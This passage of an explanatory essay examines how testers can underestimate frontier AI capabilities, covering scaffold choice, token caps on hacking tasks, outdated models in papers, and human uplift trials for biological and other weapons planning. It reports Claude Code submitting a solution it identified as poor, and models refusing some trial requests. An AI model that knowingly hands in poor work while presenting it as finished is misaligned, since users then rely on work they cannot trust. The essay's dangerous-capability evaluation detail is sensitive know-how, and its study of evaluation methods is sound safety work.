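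Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and many helped as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. The AI Security Institute cites a range of five- to twentyfold, which makes these findings sound more settled than they are, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also varied widely between tests. Training a model to follow instructions helped more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute on a test of following instructions, but didn't help on many other language tests, whereas a larger model tends to be better at most things.

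The figures are also old. Models now learn to reason step by step and use tools before release, so nobody can assume that a further fivefold gain is available beyond a current model's score. The survey also found that adapting a model to a technique typically took less than 1% of the computing used to train it. That finding is less dated, and it means that people who could never afford to train a leading model might still be able to improve one.

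METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and answering questions. All the versions came from the same original model, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. That model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's further training raised the success rate to 30%. That gain was about as large as the one METR's best agent made when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

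METR then tried to raise the trained model's score by improving the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, picked the best. This work raised the score only from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The same model scored noticeably lower with two popular open-source scaffolds than with METR's simplest one, so a badly chosen scaffold can hide a model's ability.

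METR's study probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the original model and had chosen tasks that suited the agents it already had. The study may also underestimate what further work could achieve, because METR had no direct access to the model's weights and left out some obvious techniques. Few of the tasks involved dangerous skills, which OpenAI may have done less to develop.

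These results are consistent with the reruns if the largest gains come from fixing a poor set-up. Meta's format did not let the model reason, Palisade's simple scaffold hid most of the output of the model's commands, and the original GPT-4 had not been trained to follow instructions. A model that already has suitable training and working tools has less to gain from further engineering, though none of these studies shows how much less.

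### The scaffolds programmers use

METR is best known for estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of METR's estimates use one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Triframe adds copies of the model that give advice, propose alternative actions and rate them.

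Critics objected that programmers instead use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies have tuned to their own models. Some credited these products with much of the progress in AI programming during 2025. If the critics were right, METR's time horizons would be too short.

In February 2026, METR published a comparison of Claude Code with ReAct, using Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and of Codex with Triframe, using OpenAI's GPT-5. It recalculated the results on many random redraws of its data to see how far chance could explain any difference. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, which is a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so any difference would favor Triframe, but neither result was statistically significant. Less thorough tests with several other models had not found major improvements either.

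METR looked for faults that could have lowered the commercial products' scores. It found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those answers. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result.

Judging from the transcripts, the products may have had no advantage because their makers designed them for a person who checks in on the work, and the tests had no such person. GPT-5 with Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes completed its to-do list, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

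METR's comparison is good evidence that it had not missed a large effect for these two models on these tasks, but it may have missed a moderate one. METR thinks some extra prompting, such as encouragement not to give up early, could make the products moderately better, and a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better with Codex, though it doubts this would double the time horizon. The comparison also did not cover a skilled attacker who works alongside the model and corrects it, which is closer to how people use these products.

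AISI is less confident in simple scaffolds. It says that its simple scaffold and tight token limit together make its estimates of cyber time horizons too low. It accepts this because using the same modest set-up lets it compare models over several years. AISI does not report how much each contributes to the underestimate, so its statement does not contradict METR's finding.

### Conclusions about "AI" from older models

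METR and AISI usually test new models and describe their methods, but academic papers often do neither. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using a general index of ability from the research group Epoch AI, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

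The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The models used in papers were falling about four points further behind each year. In early 2026 the most common model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Few papers say when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed the tests were run 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points if they assumed a full year, and it was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored.

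Elicitation is harder to judge because many papers don't describe it. In the audit, 524 papers with available full text tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, and only 21.2% of them reported whether the mode was on. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor or legislator who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be unable to tell that the researchers tested an outdated model with one plain question per case.

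In the audit, papers with negative conclusions had tested models about as close to the best available as papers with positive conclusions had, so it did not find that old models were behind the negative verdicts. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A paper may be right about GPT-4o, and only rerunning its test would show whether a better model also fails.

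## How much does the computing budget change the result?

Many scores are also published without a stated computing budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined 61 sources that report results on the seven tests they studied, including developers' announcements, academic papers and public leaderboards. Forty-two gave no token limit. Readers need to know the limit because some models keep solving more tasks for as long as testers let them work. If testers stop a model while its score is still rising, they have measured only the minimum it can do.

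### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

When a model works on a long task with tools, its token budget has to cover all its reading, reasoning and writing, so a tester who caps the budget also limits how long the model can work. A model that needs 3 million tokens to break into a practice computer will fail every time under a cap of 2.5 million, and it will get the same score as a model that couldn't even start the task.

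Models generally need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking exercises. For each one, it compares the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a model needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. As a tester lowers the token cap, the model runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first, while it still gets a full attempt at the short ones.

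No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour attack on a simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks, even by the most skilled model.

AISI also offers the rule of thumb that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is hard to reconcile with its own exponent, because even an exponent of 1 would mean the hour-long task uses 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task, not a thousand times as many. The rule of thumb probably exaggerates how fast token use rises with task length, but the order in which tasks drop out is the same either way.

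The relationship is also loose, and newer models may not follow it. AISI has six hacking exercises that would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

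Testers used to have a good reason to keep budgets small, because extra tokens mostly just added to the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that earlier models lost track of what they had done, could not recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. Around November 2025, new models started making good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

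AISI did this study with the AI security company Irregular. Each tested models on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffolds condensed the record of earlier work during each attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less than newer ones did.

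AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. Irregular paid up to $20 for most of its hard tasks and nearly $100 for a few. Most of the expense comes from repetition. At $10 an attempt, making five attempts at each of 100 tasks costs $5,000 per model.

AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although older models with the same kind of scaffold improved less. AISI also ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

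AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. To show what this could mean for safety decisions, it imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes log₂(50/2), or about 4.64, doublings. Each doubling therefore adds 25/4.64, or about 5.4, points. With a budget of T million tokens,

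success ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(T/2)

In a test capped at 10 million tokens, the budget can double 2.32 times, and the model would score about 17.5%. Suppose the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached 20%. This score would not trigger them, although the model would pass 20% with about 14 million tokens.

The straight line describes an average over many tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that an S-shaped curve fits success on a single task better. The curve stays near zero, climbs within a fairly narrow range of budgets and levels off. The average can still rise steadily because each doubling of the budget brings a few more tasks within reach. A score of 17.5% may therefore combine tasks the model nearly always solves with others it had no chance to finish. If one of those unfinished tasks is the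 step an attacker needs help with, the average is not much use.

### Uneven gains on seven tests

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, then checked whether the effect extends beyond hacking. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold on five tests of software work, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The team also reused AISI's data from ten models on 71 hacking exercises and from five models on The Last Ones.

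Each model made five attempts at every task under the same conditions. On the five main tests, it could submit many answers per attempt, and in half the attempts the testers told it whether each answer was right. An attempt ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

From these attempts the team drew a cumulative success curve, which gives the share of attempts that had succeeded by the time the model had used a given number of tokens. For attempt i, let sᵢ be 1 if the model ever submitted a correct answer and 0 if it did not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it first did so. The attempt counts as

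Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve at t is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and succeeds after 1 million, 4 million and 12 million tokens, but never succeeds in the other two. The curve stands at 20% from 1 million tokens, 40% from 4 million and 60% from 12 million. A test capped at 10 million would report 40%.

This method gives a score for every smaller budget without any new runs, but it assumes that a model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. METR (2026) notes that someone who expects to work for a day chooses a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week. A model told it has few tokens might work more quickly and score higher than the curve suggests. The curve also counts any correct answer as a success, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues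 counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most tests.

The table shows the average gain on the five main tests when the budget rose from the usual published level to the study's cap. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because some budgets rose much more than others.

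| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
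| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little in total because the computing budget rose by only about a third. Relative to that increase, they rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores, though an estimate from such a narrow range is rough. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap, as were all ten on the hacking exercises. HealthBench scores hardly moved, even though the budget rose more than 600-fold.

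The two large gains are uncertain. Each varied between models by nearly as much as its average. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so solving one more raises the score by more than eight percentage points. Newer models may also have seen some of those problems in training.

AISI's July post gives a larger figure for software, a rise of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. It measures the rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues started from 7.3 million and 16 million, after the models had made most of their gains. The 25% is probably a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. The post also reports a rise of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, which can't be in percentage points because the average gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was under 12 points. If the software figure is also relative,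 it means a rise from roughly 53% to 66%.

AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. On HealthBench, the models had no tools and nothing to check their advice against. That explanation fits the results, but all the models used the same scaffold, and a different one might have improved the results on the medical questions.

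How the attempts ended also helps explain the pattern. Without feedback, the model used up its budget in 34% of attempts on TerminalBench, 8% on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench. Most of the other attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A higher cap cannot help in those cases, though better prompting might.

A model that uses up its computing budget won't always do better with a larger one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly hit its limit on Cybench, a hacking test. Substantially raising the limit barely improved its success rate. Testers can find out whether a larger budget helps only by raising the limit.

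### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester can also split a large budget across several separate attempts. AISI's imaginary model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens, and a budget of 50 million could be divided into 25 such attempts. If the model has a 5% chance on every attempt at every task, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72), compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 5% of the tasks after 25 attempts at each.

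McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at the full token cap with ten attempts that shared the same number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised average success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, it added only about three points. Splitting began to help on those two benchmarks only when the total budget was close to the cap, because short attempts ran out of tokens before making progress.

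These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. A hacker can usually tell which attempt worked, because it gets them into the system. But someone with ten different pieces of medical advice may have no way to pick the best one, so the HealthBench gain would be hard to use.

### Longer time horizons and a steeper trend

Time horizons are especially sensitive to the budget because they depend on long tasks, which a token cap cuts off first. AISI usually reports the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best current models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

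The July estimate of 14 hours is extrapolated from a fitted curve. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. In May, AISI had written that without the cap success rates were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". The safest reading is that the tasks are too easy to measure the best models' time horizons.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The AI news site The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI's earlier estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, also used the smaller budget, but it covered a longer period and left out the latest models. The budget therefore explains only part of the difference between 4.7 months and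 40 days.

Going from two hours to 14 takes about 2.8 doublings. At the slower pace of one doubling every 67 to 91 days, that would take models six to eight months. If the 14-hour estimate is about right, a government that relied on the capped results could therefore be more than half a year out of date on what the best models can do.

Software work may be less sensitive to the computing budget. In METR's comparison, quadrupling Claude Code's budget made little difference, but this does not contradict AISI's findings, because the budget started at 8 million tokens, more than three times AISI's usual cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also barely improved beyond 16 million tokens. But software tasks can be much longer than the ones in these tests. In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode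 and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

The cyber-range results show a similar rise. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. In its April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview leveled off before the token limit, when it had little of the attack left to complete. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they included, also leveled off, but at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

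### Why newer models can lose more from a cap

If a tight computing budget lowers newer models' scores more than older models', that seems to conflict with Hu and Frank's finding that a demanding test format lowered small models' scores more than large models'. One would expect a more capable model to cope better with any bad test.

But a test's format and its token budget affect a model differently. Having to answer a question about grammar adds a roughly fixed amount of difficulty, which a strong model handles easily, so removing it makes little difference. Extra tokens help only a model that can use them. A weak model that makes an early mistake will waste the remaining tokens, while a strong one may still be making progress when the tester stops it.

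Flavell and Wohlwill's formula, P(success) = Pa × Pb^(1−k), can show how a token cap differs from a demanding format. The task's effect (Pb) fades as k rises, which fits demanding formats. But if a task needs at least 20 million tokens and the cap is 10 million, no model can pass, so Pb is 0. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so a higher k does not help until the model also learns to do the task within the cap.

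Large budgets matter mainly for long tasks, and Hu and Frank used short questions. A test might have a short task that takes 1 million tokens and a long one that takes 20 million. An old model can do neither, a newer model can do only the short task, and the newest can do both. Raising the cap from 2 million to 50 million tokens changes nothing for the first two models but doubles the newest one's score. If a later model learns to finish the long task in 1.5 million tokens, it will pass both tasks under either cap. On a fixed set of tasks, the gap between scores under small and large budgets should therefore grow as models become able to do long tasks and shrink once they need fewer tokens to do them. Mythos Preview had already reached that later stage on AISI's six longest exercises.

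McFadyen and colleagues have evidence for the first half of this account. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it at least twice. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six tests that the team could analyze this way, and solved those tasks more reliably on five. They used fewer tokens on only four. So the progress came mainly from solving more and harder tasks more reliably, and only partly from using fewer tokens. According to METR, there is some reason to think that new models have the largest advantage at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that an older model could hardly have reached at any price.

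Newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such trend on the other three tests. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, finds no consistent trend over time in how much models gain per token, although the largest budget they can usefully use has grown. It also reports that larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. This fits the idea that Hu and Frank's result and AISI's come from different kinds of tasks.

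On all five main tests, newer models also benefited less from splitting a budget into ten attempts. Several of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. As in Hu and Frank's results, help that mattered a great deal to weaker models mattered less to stronger ones. A tester who gives a new model many short attempts because that worked well for an older one may underestimate the new model.

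### What budget should a safety test use?

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the relevant budget is what an attacker could plausibly spend. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. An attacker who wants value for money would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but one determined to get into a particular system might spend far more.

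An attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs about $10, which even a lone criminal could afford. At the other extreme, Live Science reported that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, roughly a century of combined working time, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Brown argued that companies' safety frameworks should account for realistic high-compute use.

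Testers can't try every model at every budget an attacker might have, so AISI is working on ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could already tell successive generations of models apart with 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation takes 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But they also found it hard to predict from limited data and older models which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may therefore be enough to show that a new model is better than the last one, but not to show which dangerous tasks it could complete with a larger budget.

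## Do trials with human users miss what AI adds to biological risk?

In most hacking tests the model works alone. Making a biological weapon would still take a person in a laboratory, so developers and governments also measure how much a model helps people. They do this with uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with the internet and an AI model and another attempts it with the internet alone. The uplift is the difference between their results.

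That difference also depends on the users. Someone who asks vague questions, gives up early or can't recognize a bad answer will get less from a model than it could provide. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the largest laboratory trial so far, points out that these trials measure the combination of a model's maximum capability and people's ability to use it. Poor prompting is part of what a government needs to measure if it wants to know what beginners can do with current chatbots, but if it wants to know what the model could do for a practiced user, poor prompting is an auxiliary demand that makes the result too low.

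### Small trials with early models

In 2023 the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some without. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI tested GPT-4 in early 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the result as at most a mild, non-significant improvement in accuracy. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

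The trials were too small to detect a moderate effect, though many people found their results reassuring. If RAND split its 15 teams evenly, then by a standard calculation it had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the average team with AI did better than about 93% of the teams without it. For OpenAI's 50 biologists, also assuming an even split, the figure is about 79%. Some of RAND's participants also struggled with models that refused to help. The results are more than two years old and concern models far weaker than today's.

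### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Until 2025, the public trials that involved real laboratory work had at most ten participants. The research group Active Site then recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

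The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus and attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials they needed. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

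The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given how few people succeeded without AI, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

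Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps used to track progress through the tasks.

When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that it helped at all at about 85%. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned result. Still, the trial suggests that mid-2025 models were more likely to give beginners a modest benefit than none, and unlikely to give them a very large one.

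### Poor questions and wrong answers

Participants had four hours of training in using AI, but their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model.

This looks like under-elicitation, though more prompting of the same kind probably would not have helped much, because people who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. Better prompting might have helped, but the trial had no group of skilled AI users for comparison.

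The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a task in which participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. Before doing anything by hand, they had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which they could do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

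But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces. The notebooks show that, of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more chose an unsuitable method. That left only 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%, though it could be lower if the people with wrong plans were also clumsier.

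These counts show where people with AI failed, but they don't explain why the two groups did about equally well, because the internet group had to make the same choice and requested the right materials about as often.

The reanalysis also changes what we can conclude about the models from the null result. The trial missed an ability if users never asked for the right pieces and the model could have supplied them, but it correctly recorded a weakness if users asked and the model was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found both problems. The mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes, and they performed badly when prompts were poorly written. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poor prompts better, so the trial may have been accurate for the models it tested and still be a poor guide to current ones.

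### The Virology Capabilities Test

The laboratory result surprised many experts because AI models were already beating virologists on written questions. The best-known set of such questions is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical problems in virology, often with an image. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers must select all and only the correct ones.

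Expert virologists score about 22% on average. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialties. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% that June.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. They gave people with little biology experience eight sets of computer-based problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so extra time may explain part of the beginners' lead.

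Across all eight sets, the study reports that AI made beginners "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. The estimated share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. CSIS cites a similar result from the AI Security Institute, in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. This also means that their probability of success rose by a factor of less than 4.7.

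Even these large gains understate what the models could do, because beginners often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49.2% by themselves, while beginners using them scored 25.3%. On another set of questions, LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. If the beginners had copied the best model's answers, they would have done better on both.

The users did not always lower the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, beginners with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Testing only the model can therefore underestimate what a person and a model achieve together.

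Only ten people answered the trial's written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the results depend heavily on those ten. Some participants had experience testing language models, which an ordinary beginner would lack.

AI also gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper that the problem was based on, and they suspect that this removed the part where AI would have helped most. The result is hard to interpret because the model refused some requests and participants accidentally received incomplete instructions.

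### Trials by AI developers

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial with human users for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some of them used a version of Claude without safeguards. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections.

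In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the plan fail. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview write plans by itself, with extra tools, to see whether the human users had limited its performance.

| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical errors |
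|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete plan. Poor prompting probably does not explain the failures, because the model alone made about as many errors as the people using it. This check makes the null result much more useful. The groups were tiny, though, and chance or differences in the schedule may explain why the result was worse for Opus 4.6 than for the older Opus 4.5.

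Anthropic tried another remedy with Mythos 5, pairing each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. The teams' task was to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Anthropic reports that two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all the teams with one, and suggests that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

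Six teams are too few to support that conclusion. If specialists and non-specialists were equally good, non-specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also had no team working without AI, so it did not measure uplift directly. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

In a much larger trial, published by Gupta and colleagues in July 2026, Amazon asked 527 participants with limited training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The model produced what Amazon called material uplift only for radiological weapons, and it had the least effect on biological plans.

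In biology, 49 people used the model from the start and 90 did not. By the calculation I applied to the older trials, the trial would have had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the average plan written with AI beat about 69% of those written without it. Amazon also corrected for testing many measures at once, which made significance harder to reach.

Its definition of material uplift was also strict. The model had to make a significant and sizable difference both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one of the four fields, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. A model could therefore help people write new plans, make their revisions worse, and still be reported as giving "no material uplift."

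The revision test could also exaggerate a model's contribution. Participants first wrote a plan without AI, then improved it with AI on a second day. No group spent a second day revising without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

### Is hands-on skill a real barrier?

There are good reasons to think these written trials overstate the danger, since nobody carried out the plans. CSIS points out that even a person with a flawless plan needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them. Part of that skill is hard to write down, and biologists call it tacit knowledge. It includes manual technique and the ability to see that an experiment is going wrong.

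On this view, the laboratory trial gave the right result, because beginners could not turn the models' extensive knowledge of virology into finished work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the questions in written tests and use the right terms. Their trial also removed obstacles that a real attacker would face, since it supplied the laboratory and the materials and treated the tasks separately. Even if a participant had completed every task, that would not have shown that someone could carry out the whole project alone.

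Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. Every year, about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter a competition to engineer biological systems.

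The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But the other two core tasks were harder than expected, and few people completed all three. Many beginners can evidently learn basic skills, but this does not show that they could complete a whole project.

Persistence could change the result in either direction. Twenty-five of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions even though they were paid, and a would-be attacker might also give up. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, all of which the trial prohibited.

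The need for human skill may also shrink as laboratories automate. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's model can carry out on its own. A trial in which beginners do everything by hand cannot measure this ability, though success in a simulation would not show that a model could run a real laboratory.

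Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would show whether better advice is enough to help beginners finish. Adding a group that works with experienced AI users, as in Anthropic's rice exercise, would show how much the beginners' prompting had held them back. If that group also failed at the bench despite correct plans, there would be much stronger evidence that the physical work is itself a barrier. METR proposes running such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

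## What if the model refuses or holds back?

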